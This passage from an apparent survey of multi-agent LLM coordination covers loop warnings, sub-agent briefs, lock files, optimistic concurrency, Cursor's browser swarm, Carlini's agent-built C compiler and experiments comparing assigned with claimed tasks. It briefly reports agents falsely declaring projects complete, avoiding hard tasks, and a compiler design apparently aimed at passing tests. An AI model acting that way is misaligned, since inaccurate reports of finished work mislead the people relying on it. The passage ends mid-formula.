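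*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues more generally against letting a model decide what happens next and when to stop. The model samples each decision from a probability distribution, so a long run is likely to contain a wrong one. If each decision is right 99% of the time, the chance of 50 correct decisions in a row is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. However, a run can often recover from a wrong decision. In Magentic-One, a pointless search wastes one step, and the orchestrator may correct course at its next check. The argument is stronger for decisions that no later check can reverse, such as declaring the task finished.

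Some systems from 2026 use ordinary code for part of this job. The system in *RegoMender* (2026) repairs programs in Rego, a language for writing access rules and other policies. If the error remains the same for five attempts, it restores the code from before the stall and has an agent study the failed repairs. No model has to judge progress, but the rule may discard useful work when a repair needs several edits before the error changes.

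The system in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) keeps ledgers like Magentic-One's for tax decisions, but uses fixed code to assign subtasks, check results and limit retries. Fixed code can do this because the order of the subtasks is known in advance. The system in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which does mathematical research, keeps a language model as orchestrator but stores each task's owner and status in an external ledger. Only the orchestrator can change the ledger, so a sub-agent cannot mark its own task as finished.

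### Acting on a loop warning

Code can detect repeated tool calls in most systems, but the right response depends on why the agent is repeating itself. *RADAgent* (2026) automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data. Its open model tended to repeat a tool call instead of recognising that the task was complete. No work remained, so when the program detected the repetition, it simply prompted the model to write its summary. It intervened 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases.

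Li, Yan and colleagues tested automatic warnings in their system, which attempted all 165 GAIA validation questions with at most eight orchestrator steps for each. A program issued a warning when, for example, the orchestrator repeated an action, alternated between two actions, or stopped finding new sources and facts. Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 had at least one warning. On average, 58% of the tokens in those 56 runs came after the first warning.

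Stopping at the first warning would therefore have saved a lot of tokens, but it would also have ended some runs that produced usable answers. The published counts imply that 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer had received a warning. The system itself classified these answers as usable. Of 30 such answers that Li, Yan and colleagues checked, 12 were correct.

The researchers also ran a pilot on ten medium-difficulty questions in which the orchestrator had to respond to the warnings. It had to vary its searches after a loop warning and open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer, compared with 62% of medium-difficulty runs without these rules. If the true success rate were still 62%, eight or more successes would occur about one time in five, so the pilot is too small to show that the rules helped.

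Microsoft's current version of Magentic-One's design still relies on a model to judge whether the agents are looping. *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announces a stable release in which a manager agent checks a progress ledger after every round and can reset the team. Developers can limit the number of rounds, stalls and resets, and the example sets these limits to 10, 3 and 2. The round limit ends a run even if the manager never detects a loop. The announcement doesn't report how often the manager detects one.

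### Dividing a research question

Magentic-One's agents take turns, so two of them can't start the same search at once. Anthropic's research system runs sub-agents in parallel, which saves time but makes this kind of duplication possible. A lead agent plans the research and usually starts three to five sub-agents. Each searches in its own context and returns its findings to the lead agent, which can then start more sub-agents or write the answer. Another agent adds the citations.

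In the earlier example from Anthropic, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", so the sub-agents could not tell which part of the topic each should cover. Two of them duplicated each other's work on supply chains, while a third studied the 2021 shortage of chips for cars.

Anthropic's remedy was to require four things in every brief:

- an objective
- a format for the results
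- guidance on which tools and sources to use
- clear boundaries for the task.

The boundaries matter most for avoiding duplication. For the chip question, one sub-agent might explain the causes of the 2021 shortage and leave everything after 2022 to another, which would cover current supply without the history. Each objective defines what to find, and the boundary keeps a sub-agent from researching the other's part when a search turns up something interesting.

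Course slides from UT Austin give a complete example of instructions for a sub-agent that has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. The sub-agent must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one small fix, without editing anything. It may search only two folders. It must stop after finding one testable cause or after 12 minutes, which also limits how long it can loop.

Anthropic also added rules about how many agents to start, because early versions sometimes launched 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Using fewer agents on a small question reduces the chance of overlap. The lead agent's instructions now suggest one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, and two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison. Complex research may need more than ten sub-agents with clearly separate responsibilities.

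### What the 90.2% gain shows

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a Claude Opus 4 agent leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could mean an increase from about 10% to 19% or from about 50% to 95%.

Anthropic's example of a task that suited the team was finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task is easy to divide without overlap because each sub-agent can take different companies. Many research questions have no such obvious way to divide the work.

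Anthropic's teams also use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents (15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A good part of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens. Anthropic argues that separate contexts let a team make use of more tokens than a single agent could, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a team from the effect of using more tokens.

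None of these figures measures how much duplication the better briefs prevented. Anthropic could measure this by giving the same questions to the same number of sub-agents, once with short briefs and once with full ones, and counting how many searches and pages overlap each time.

### Briefs and training in 2026

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, describe a similar problem with short briefs. Sub-agents given only a task instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the main agent had already confirmed. Lan and colleagues therefore require each brief to explain why the subtask matters, what the team has established, what remains uncertain and which directions it has ruled out. A good brief needs both these additions, which help a sub-agent avoid repeating earlier work, and Anthropic's boundaries, which mainly separate sub-agents that work at the same time.

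Lan and colleagues collected runs that followed these rules, removed those with faults such as repeated identical tool calls, and trained a model on the rest. The trained model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, against 43.4 for the original model. But the original model ran without sub-agents or any other way of managing its context, so the gain combines the effects of delegation, training and fuller briefs.

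In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues trained the main agent and sub-agents together using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the results of its attempts. If every agent shares the credit for a correct answer, training can reward a sub-agent whose report was misleading. They therefore had a judge label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. Helpful reports receive no penalty when the team fails, and harmful ones receive no reward when it succeeds.

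Compared with shared credit, this raised BrowseComp accuracy by 2.49 percentage points and lowered "critical-path cost" by 24.5%. This cost counts the main agent's steps, $N_M$, and adds the steps of the slowest sub-agent in each parallel batch:

$$C_{\text{crit}} = N_M + \sum_g \max_i N_{g,i}.$$

Here $N_{g,i}$ is the number of steps that sub-agent $i$ takes in batch $g$. Suppose the main agent takes 5 steps and starts three sub-agents that take 10, 10 and 4. The critical-path cost is 15, although the team takes 29 steps in total. If the second sub-agent only duplicates the first, removing it eliminates 10 steps but leaves the critical-path cost at 15. The 24.5% reduction therefore means that the longest chain of work became shorter, but it gives little information about duplication.

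Wu and colleagues also measure "speedup", the total number of steps divided by the critical-path cost. Duplicated work can improve this score. In the example, removing the duplicate lowers it from 1.93 to 1.27. They acknowledge that redundant sub-agents can inflate speedup, and recommend considering it together with accuracy and total tokens.

### When the plan comes too early

The lead agent can divide the work badly even in a careful brief, because it writes the brief before the sub-agents have done any research. Two subtasks that look separate may lead to the same documents, or one may turn out to depend on the other. Anthropic's lead agent can't redirect its sub-agents while it waits for a whole batch to finish, and the sub-agents can't coordinate with one another. The lead agent can improve the division in the next batch, but by then the sub-agents have already done the overlapping work.

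*Argus* (2026) proposes dividing the work according to what the agents have found so far. Its Navigator organises the evidence in a shared graph, looks for missing pieces and sends each new searcher to find a specific one. This is closer to Magentic-One, whose Orchestrator can revise the plan as the team learns more. It also reintroduces part of Magentic-One's weakness, because it depends on the Navigator correctly judging which pieces are still missing.

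Frequent checks take time as well. Magentic-One needed dozens of model calls for most problems, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes per task. Dividing the work at the start is cheaper when the parts are obvious, as with the list of companies. Otherwise, a short first round of research could give the lead agent a better basis for its briefs.

Anthropic's later guidance, *Building multi-agent systems*, still recommends parallel agents particularly for search and research. In its 2025 account, Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does. Overlap also does more harm in code, because sub-agents that edit the same file can destroy each other's work, whereas sub-agents that read the same web page only waste tokens. The software company Cursor came to divide tasks between planners and workers, but this division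 doesn't settle which agent may change which file.

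## Lock files on large codebases: Cursor and the C compiler

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, began without planners. In November 2025 one of its engineers, Wilson Lin, started building a web browser with agents as a side project. Lin described the work in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) and, in more detail, in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026). A single agent soon lost track of the job and kept declaring success far too early. Lin then had it map the dependencies between parts of the job, and manually started more agents on those parts. The work went faster, but the results were not much better, and the agents could not communicate. In the next version, the agents had to organise themselves.

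### One lock for twenty agents

All the agents had equal status and shared one file that listed what each agent was doing. An agent checked the file, claimed a task and updated its status. The file had a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task at once, and only the agent holding the lock was supposed to change the file.

Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some edited the file without locking it at all. Better prompts didn't help. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three working freely, or one to three according to the February account, because they spent most of their time waiting.

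A little arithmetic suggests how long they must have held it. Suppose an agent spends time $h$ holding the lock for each task and time $w$ working without it. One agent alone finishes a task every $w+h$. Since only one agent can hold the lock at a time, the whole team can't finish tasks faster than one every $h$. Measured in single agents, the team's maximum output is therefore

$$\frac{w+h}{h}.$$

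If an agent needs the lock for 30 seconds of a 20-minute task, at most 40 agents can work at once, and the lock would barely slow a team of twenty. A maximum of two or three means each agent held the lock for a third to half of its time. Editing a list takes far less time than that, so the agents probably kept the lock while they did the work itself.

Lin also gave the agents a tool for waiting until a teammate had finished something, but they rarely used it.

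### Reading freely and checking before writing

Lin then replaced the lock with *optimistic concurrency control*, a method database researchers proposed in 1979. It assumes that conflicts are rare, so anyone may read at any time, and the system checks for a conflict only when somebody writes. If the data has changed since the writer last read it, the system rejects the write.

In the household example, suppose agents B and C both read version 12 of the task list and see that nobody has taken the categories. B writes its claim first, which creates version 13. C's claim is still based on version 12, so the system rejects it. C reads the list again, sees B's name next to the categories and takes the totals instead.

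No agent has to remember to release anything, and an agent that crashes while reading the list blocks nobody. Lin found this version simpler and more robust. The rejection also wastes little work, because C has only chosen a task. If the rejection came after C had done the work, C might have to start over, which is why *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the method slightly slower than running two agents one after the other on tasks designed to conflict.

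But Cursor's agents still avoided difficult tasks. They made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for a hard problem or for making a whole feature work end to end. The code kept changing for long periods without the browser getting much better.

The new method could not have fixed this, because it only decides whether to accept a claim, and an agent that always claims trivial tasks breaks no rule. A large task, such as laying out a page, takes longer and touches more files, so it is more likely to collide with other agents' work. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy. Training may also have contributed. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor later found that agents had learned to leave core code alone, which is sensible when they work on an existing program alongside people.

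### Planners, workers and a judge that did not last

Cursor next gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and started workers for the individual tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan written at the start was hard to change.

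The following version merged planning into the executor and dropped the judge, since agents had become reasonably good at finishing what they were told to do. The executor now had to plan, explore, start workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was done. It sometimes went to sleep, wrote code itself or announced that the project was complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs.

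In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker takes a single task, works on its own copy of the code, and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a report with the result and any concerns or departures from the plan.

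This moves the job of avoiding duplicate work from the workers to the planners. It also makes someone responsible for the large problems, even if no worker takes on a whole one.

Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers and one integrator, the team hit the same limit as with the single lock, so Lin removed the integrator. Workers then resolved their own merge conflicts, and Cursor accepted that two agents would sometimes waste tokens reworking the same code in exchange for a simpler system.

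The browser run lasted about a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin put the peak at about 2,000 agents, with roughly 300 on each machine. Most commits (saved sets of changes) had no merge conflict, which Lin credits to the way the planners divided the work. One agent needed a JavaScript engine that other agents were still writing, so it used an existing one in the meantime instead of writing its own.

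Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, called it buggy and incomplete. Simon Willison, a programmer who tried it for a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), noted that the project's automatic checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. After Cursor fixed this, the browser built and displayed real pages, with some misplaced icons and badly styled buttons.

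Lin concludes that the right amount of structure lies somewhere in the middle, because agents conflict, duplicate work and drift from the goal when there is too little, and the system becomes fragile when there is too much. This is reasonable but hard to apply, since it doesn't specify how much structure a builder should use.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the structure. Cursor switched models during the project and kept rewriting the prompts, and Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the models or the program around them. For example, telling a planner to generate "many tasks" produced only a few, while asking for 20 to 100 produced a much more ambitious plan. That change alone would reduce collisions, because it gives the workers more separate tasks. Cursor did not publish a run in which the same models built the same browser under the earlier scheme.

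### The same design on a smaller program

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) compares the version of Cursor's system used in the browser project with a newer one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual alone, with the same models and time limit. The newer version passed more of a hidden test suite with every combination of models. After four hours, its scores ranged from 73% to 85%, compared with 11% to 77% for the older version.

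The coordination figures that The Decoder reports come from the runs with one model, Grok 4.5.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old version averaged about one merge conflict per commit on SQLite, and 1,173 agents had conflicts in one file. Most commits to the browser had gone through without any. SQLite was probably harder to divide, because most parts of a database depend on the same core, while a browser has many fairly separate parts, such as fonts, page styles and scripts.

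Planners also duplicated work, building the same thing in different ways when they had no information about each other. The old run's 54 packages included three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. Cursor had moved the choice of tasks from the workers to several planners, but each planner chose without access to the others' choices. In the new version, planners record design decisions in shared documents, and code that follows a decision links back to the document.

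This comparison is better evidence than the browser project, but it doesn't show which change helped. Cursor had also added a new version-control system and a neutral agent for resolving conflicts. The new run made about 70 times fewer commits, so conflicts could have fallen even if each commit was just as likely to cause one. Both versions used planners, so the comparison also doesn't show whether planners are better than locks.

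### Claiming a task by writing a file

Carlini's compiler project, which Anthropic published in February 2026, kept equal agents and lock files. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust. A simple script started a new session whenever an agent's last one ended. The agents had no orchestrator and no way to send each other messages.

The agents shared the code through git, a program that keeps a history of a project's files and merges changes from different people. Each agent worked on its own copy, and could *pull* other agents' changes from the shared copy or *push* its own changes back. Git rejects a push if the shared copy has changed since the agent last pulled.

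The locks were small text files in a folder called `current_tasks/`. An agent that wanted to work on if-statements went through these steps:

1. It wrote a file called `parse_if_statement.txt` in the folder and pushed it to the shared copy. This was its claim.
2. It did the work on its own copy.
3. It pulled the other agents' changes, merged them with its own and pushed the result.
4. It removed the lock file, and its session ended.

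Suppose two agents create the same lock file at about the same time. Git accepts the first push and rejects the second, because the shared copy has changed. When the second agent pulls, git reports a conflict between the two versions of the file. The agent sees that another agent has the task and picks a different one. This works only if the two versions differ, because git merges identical files without reporting a conflict, and both agents would then think they had the task. In the version of the procedure in UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, each agent writes its own name in the file so that the contents differ.

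Carlini's locks keep other agents off a task, but agents obtain them through the same kind of check as in optimistic concurrency control. Cursor's twenty agents shared one lock, whereas Carlini's agents had one for each task. An agent that found a task taken could therefore move on instead of waiting, and a forgotten lock would block only one task. That matters because agents can fail in odd ways, such as when one accidentally killed its own loop with a command meant to stop another process.

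The lock files did not prevent all duplicated work. Carlini noticed that the agents often rewrote functions the compiler already had, and he assigned one agent to find and merge the copies. Two agents can hold locks on different tasks and still write the same helper function, because neither task's name includes it.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

For much of the project, the agents could easily find separate tasks. The compiler had to pass test suites with hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent took a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, and tried to get it to compile.

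The agents then tried to compile the Linux kernel and got stuck. The kernel is one very large program, and a bug anywhere in the compiler can stop the kernel from working. Every agent ran into the same bug, wrote a fix and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

The locks did not help here, because a lock can spread agents across separate tasks only after someone has found those tasks. If one agent had claimed "make the kernel work", the other fifteen would have had nothing to do. If the agents had each claimed a differently named part of the job, they would still all have hit the same bug first.

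Something similar happened at Cursor when Lin required the code to be free of errors before every commit. A single typo could stop all the agents, and many left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin then tolerated small errors for a while and left them to a separate clean-up pass at the end, so the agents no longer all turned to the same mistake. The browser could be slightly broken for an hour without much harm, but agents can do little with a kernel that doesn't start.

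Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler that already compiles Linux correctly. A C compiler translates each source file separately, and another program, the linker, joins the results. It is therefore possible to build one kernel with two compilers. The new test program worked like this:

1. It chose a random small part of the kernel's files for Claude's compiler and compiled all the rest with GCC.
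2. It checked whether the resulting kernel worked.
3. If it worked, the files in that part were not the source of the trouble.
4. If it failed, the fault lay somewhere in that part. The program could then move some of those files back to GCC and test again, until only a few suspects remained.

Because each agent gave Claude's compiler a different random part of the kernel, agents usually had different files that it got wrong. If the compiler mistranslates 40 of the kernel's files and each agent gives it a random 5% of the total, an agent will have two of the bad files on average, and any two agents will have only about a 10% chance of sharing one. When every agent compiled the whole kernel, all of them had the same bad files and met the same one first. Narrowing the search is also quick. If a part has 512 files and one is bad, halving the list of suspects each time finds it in nine further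 builds.

Agents working on different files can still hit the same bug if the compiler mistranslates a very common C construct. The method works best once the agents have fixed the common bugs and each remaining bug affects only a few files.

Some failures also appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled two particular files, each of which worked without the other. Cutting the list in half can miss these failures, because if the two files end up in different halves, both halves pass. Carlini therefore also needed delta debugging, which shrinks a failing set step by step while checking that it still fails. In the version that UT Austin teaches, a program tests part of the set, then the remainder, and if neither fails alone, it tests pairs of files. Twenty files make 190 pairs, so shrinking the set first reduces the number of tests.

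Carlini had used random selection earlier to save time on ordinary tests. Each agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of them. The sample stayed the same for each agent, so an agent could tell whether its latest change had broken something. Because samples differed between agents, the team still covered all the tests.

The GCC method requires a finished program that does the same job and can replace the new one piece by piece, which few projects have. A person also had to think of the method. Critics quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and work around the kernel bug.

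### What the compiler cost and what is missing

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three kinds of processor, though it calls GCC for a small part of the x86 boot code. It also compiles the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom.

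The programs the compiler produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. In a review that Willison quotes, Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, compared the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He also thought some of its design was meant to pass tests rather than to be generally correct.

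Carlini and Lin both work for the companies whose systems they describe, and neither tried building the same program with a single agent and the same budget. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes an informal comparison for the browser, in which one person and one Codex agent wrote a 20,000-line browser in three days. This browser could also display web pages, but it was a much smaller project, and the person guided the agent throughout.

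Controlled studies of smaller projects suggest that the extra agents may not have been worth their cost. On randomly chosen programs, Lyu and colleagues found that Codex's sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a team of Claude Code agents finished complex projects faster and more cheaply than agents working in sequence, but the team's code passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than the sequential version. Giving closely connected files to the same agent produced better results. A browser or a compiler is much larger than these projects, though, and one agent might need months to write a million lines.

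Carlini never ran the sixteen agents without lock files, so nobody knows how much duplicated work the locks prevented. Without locks, agents picking at random from 300 failing tests would waste only about 2.5% of their effort on collisions. But these agents tended to choose the most obvious problem, so they might have collided on the test suites almost as badly as they did on the kernel.

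## Assigning tasks compared with letting agents claim them

Unlike Lin and Carlini, Mieczkowski and colleagues compared assigning and claiming in a controlled experiment. Their teams worked on the same twenty small programming subtasks. Either a program assigned the subtasks before the run, or the agents claimed them from a list.

### Twenty subtasks and their dependencies

Each subtask was to write one Python function in its own file, given a precise description and tests the agents could run. The functions belonged to a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data, or a set of tools for drawing images. Each team had one to five agents, all using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2).

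Some functions formed a chain in which each needed the one before it. In the mathematics library, for example, the variance function uses the mean function. The chain contained 2 of the 20 subtasks in the highly parallel version, 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial version. Agents could write the remaining functions in any order.

Under the first scheme, the program assigned subtasks to the agents in turn, except that it gave the whole chain to one agent. Under the second, every agent received a list of all twenty subtasks, with their owners and statuses, at the start of each round. It could then claim a subtask, edit files, run the tests or mark its work as complete. The system rejected claims on subtasks whose dependencies were unfinished, and a lock stopped agents from editing a file that a teammate held.

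### What five agents could gain

Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, estimates how much faster $s$ workers can finish a job than one worker. If they can share out a fraction $p$ of the work and must do the rest one step at a time, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}.$$

Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes for a job with $p = 0.9$. Five agents still need 10 minutes for the serial part, but they finish the other 90 minutes of work in 18. The total is 28 minutes, which is about 3.6 times as fast as one agent. With $p = 0.5$ five agents are only 1.7 times as fast, and with $p = 0.2$ only 1.2 times. Even with unlimited agents, the speedup could not exceed 10, 2 and 1.25 respectively.

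The law assumes that the other workers wait during the serial part. That is too strict for these teams, because one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions. If all subtasks took equally long, five agents could finish the highly parallel version five times as fast as one agent without breaking any dependency. The 3.6 is therefore a useful benchmark, but a team could exceed it.

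On the highly parallel version, teams with assigned subtasks still had a typical speedup of only 2.19 across team sizes, significantly below the limit the law sets. GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams accounted for most of the shortfall, while Claude's teams were not significantly below that limit. As the law predicts, teams gained less from extra agents when the chain was longer.

### Claiming made teams slower than one agent

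| Median | Assigned | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over a single agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during a run | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speedup of 0.88 means the typical claiming team took about 14% longer than one agent. Claiming teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent used tokens without completing anything. Larger claiming teams used more tokens but were no faster than smaller ones.

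The comparison probably makes claiming look better than it is, because Mieczkowski and colleagues excluded runs that reached the round limit and repeated them up to twice. Only teams whose agents claimed tasks needed repeats. There were 91 repeats in total, 60 of them for GPT-5.2, in a design with 225 claiming runs per model.

The test failures are harder to interpret. Whenever an agent ran the tests, the system ran all of them, apparently including those for functions nobody had written yet. A slower team that tested more often could therefore record more failures without any conflict. The final programs might have shown whether conflicts caused the failures, but a run counted as successful once the agents had marked all twenty subtasks complete, whether or not the tests passed.

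### Why the list and the lock did not prevent conflicts

Teams whose agents claimed tasks had three kinds of conflict: concurrent writes, rewrites, and functions written before the ones they depended on were done. The list and the lock should have made all three rare.

The list was current only at the start of a round. All agents then replied at the same time, so none could see what the others were choosing. In the first round of one Gemini run, all three agents said they had claimed the first subtask, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. An agent could also put a claim and the finished code in the same reply, so a rejection would come after it had already done the work.

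Long chains made such collisions more likely. In the highly serial version, only five subtasks were open at the start. Once the team had finished the four independent ones, only one subtask was open at a time for up to five agents.

Once an agent released its lock on a file, another agent could overwrite the file, even in the same round. The list showed which subtasks were finished, but apparently nothing stopped an agent from editing the files for those subtasks.

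The ban on early starts had a similar gap, because it applied to claiming subtasks but not to editing code. In one run with four Claude agents, an agent reported that it had written the code for subtasks 6 to 16 and was still waiting for subtask 5. It sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds. The message listed the sender as the owner of subtask 5, so the agent may have been waiting for its own work.

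A stricter system could accept or reject each claim before the agent writes any code, and let only the owner edit the file. This would add an exchange to each subtask. The exchange could take up a large share of the total time for a function that takes seconds to write, but it would hardly matter for a job that takes an hour.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Claiming did better on one measure, how far the slowest agent in a round finished behind the average agent. The gap was typically 1.42 seconds when agents claimed subtasks and 2.64 seconds when subtasks were assigned. In the household example, if agent B is slow to finish the file reader, a fixed assignment means B must still be the one to do the categories, even if agent C is idle. If the agents can claim subtasks, C can start the categories as soon as the reader is ready.

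In one Gemini team, an idle agent offered to take over a teammate's pending subtasks, but nobody reassigned them. The idle agent spent later rounds congratulating the teammate on each completed function. In that run, 45% of the replies contributed nothing to the work.

Agents picking up each other's work may not be the only reason for the shorter wait. An agent that sends a brief message replies faster than one that writes several functions, so the gap between agents' reply times would also shrink if they all did less in each round. Claiming saved about a second per round, which did not make up for its other drawbacks.

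### When the leader is also a language model

The experiment covers only small teams, and it gave the assigned teams an unusual advantage. The program that divided the work had a complete, correct list of subtasks and dependencies in advance, so it could not misjudge them, whereas Cursor's planners can. The results therefore show the value of a correct, fixed plan, which an orchestrator may not be able to produce.

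The same group added a real leader in a follow-up study, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026). They gave teams of five agents three kinds of work: exploring a dataset, fixing bugs in a program, and extending a library. They compared several ways of organising the team, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with ten trials for each combination.

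In one arrangement, a leader assigned work to four other agents throughout the run. In another, five equal agents organised themselves. In a third, a leader divided the work at the start and could not change the plan afterwards. The group's own system, LATTE, combines assigning with claiming. Its leader keeps a graph of the subtasks and their dependencies, but any idle worker can claim a subtask that is ready.

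| | Leader assigns | Equal agents | Fixed plan | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 74% | 58% | 80% |
| Minutes | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Tokens | 379,000 | 419,000 | 297,000 | 148,000 |

The times and token counts come from successful trials only. Teams with a leader overwrote earlier work less often than teams of equal agents (22.8 times per trial compared with 35.4), but they were slower and slightly less accurate. So the clear advantage of assigned work in the first experiment disappeared when a model assigned the tasks.

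The fixed plan did well only when the leader could know the subtasks in advance. On the library task, where the instructions listed the required functions, it scored 40%, the same as LATTE, while equal agents scored 27%. On the debugging task, it scored 44%, while equal agents fixed everything. Agents often discover a bug's cause only after they start work, and under the fixed plan they could not add a subtask for it.

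LATTE's workers overwrote earlier work only 4.3 times per trial. If two workers claim the same subtask, the system accepts only the first claim. Workers can also add subtasks they discover. The leader receives a warning when a worker has done nothing for more than four rounds, and can release that worker's subtask for another to claim, which happened in 36% of trials. Subtasks took an average of 39.2 seconds with LATTE, compared with 75.6 seconds under the fixed plan.

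LATTE used fewer tokens than equal agents, and the difference was statistically significant, but its advantages in accuracy and time were not. LATTE also limits what each agent reads, and it activates workers only when there is work for them. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test LATTE without claiming, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from letting workers choose their tasks.

### Claims on longer jobs

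The best results for claiming come from longer tasks and newer models. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system without a main agent that runs on top of Codex or Claude Code. Agents claim items from a queue and share findings as they work. The first agent to claim an item gets it, no agent can hold two unfinished items, and all agents can see which agent owns each item. Each agent works on its own copy and submits its own complete solution, so duplicated work can't destroy another agent's file.

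The table shows results on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work in a command-line terminal. They are averages over three runs.

| Model | | One agent | With sub-agents | DeLM, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Success | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| | Minutes | 27 | 20 | 17 |
| | Cost per task | $9 | $26 | $14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Success | 82% | 80% | 93% |
| | Minutes | 131 | 139 | 65 |
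| | Cost per task | $20 | $31 | $18 |

With both models, DeLM was faster and cheaper than a main agent with sub-agents. With GPT-6 Astra, it still cost about 50% more than a single agent. The differences in success are less certain, because there were only ten tasks and GPT-6 Astra's results varied a lot between runs. Mao and colleagues also chose tasks that took Codex between 15 minutes and an hour, since a single agent often finishes a short task before coordination can help.

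They then hid the owner of each item and whether the other agents were still running. With this information, two agents had been 1.54 times as fast as one with GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast with Opus 5.5. Without it, they were only 0.87 and 0.82 times as fast, about the same as the claiming teams in the Princeton experiment. The agents tended to claim overlapping work and noticed only after both had spent time on it. As with Carlini's lock files, preventing two claims on the same item did not prevent duplicated work.

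Visible claims don't prevent all duplicated work either. In a four-agent run, two agents began adjusting the same five measurements of an optical device. One then saw the other's claim, stopped its search and returned to a different part of the design. The duplicated work ended early because the agent could check the claims during a task, whereas the Princeton agents received a new list only between rounds.

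DeLM also assigns some of the work. The first agent reserves a part of the job for itself and lists complementary parts for the others, so they don't all start from the same undivided task. Any agent can revise the list later. This avoids much of the waiting that a main agent can cause. On one task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for sub-agents, while four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster.

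### Measuring redundancy between agents

These studies count conflicts or measure speed, but neither gives the share of work that agents duplicate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure for redundancy. The study first covered 180 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure (Kim and Liu, 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*), and a later revision covers 260. It used six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them released in 2025.

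Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three sub-agents. In a decentralised team, three agents debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its sub-agents can also exchange messages. None of these teams claims tasks from a list, so the study compares assignment with discussion.

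They define redundancy in two different ways. In their methods, it is the average similarity between the agents' outputs. A program turns each output into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

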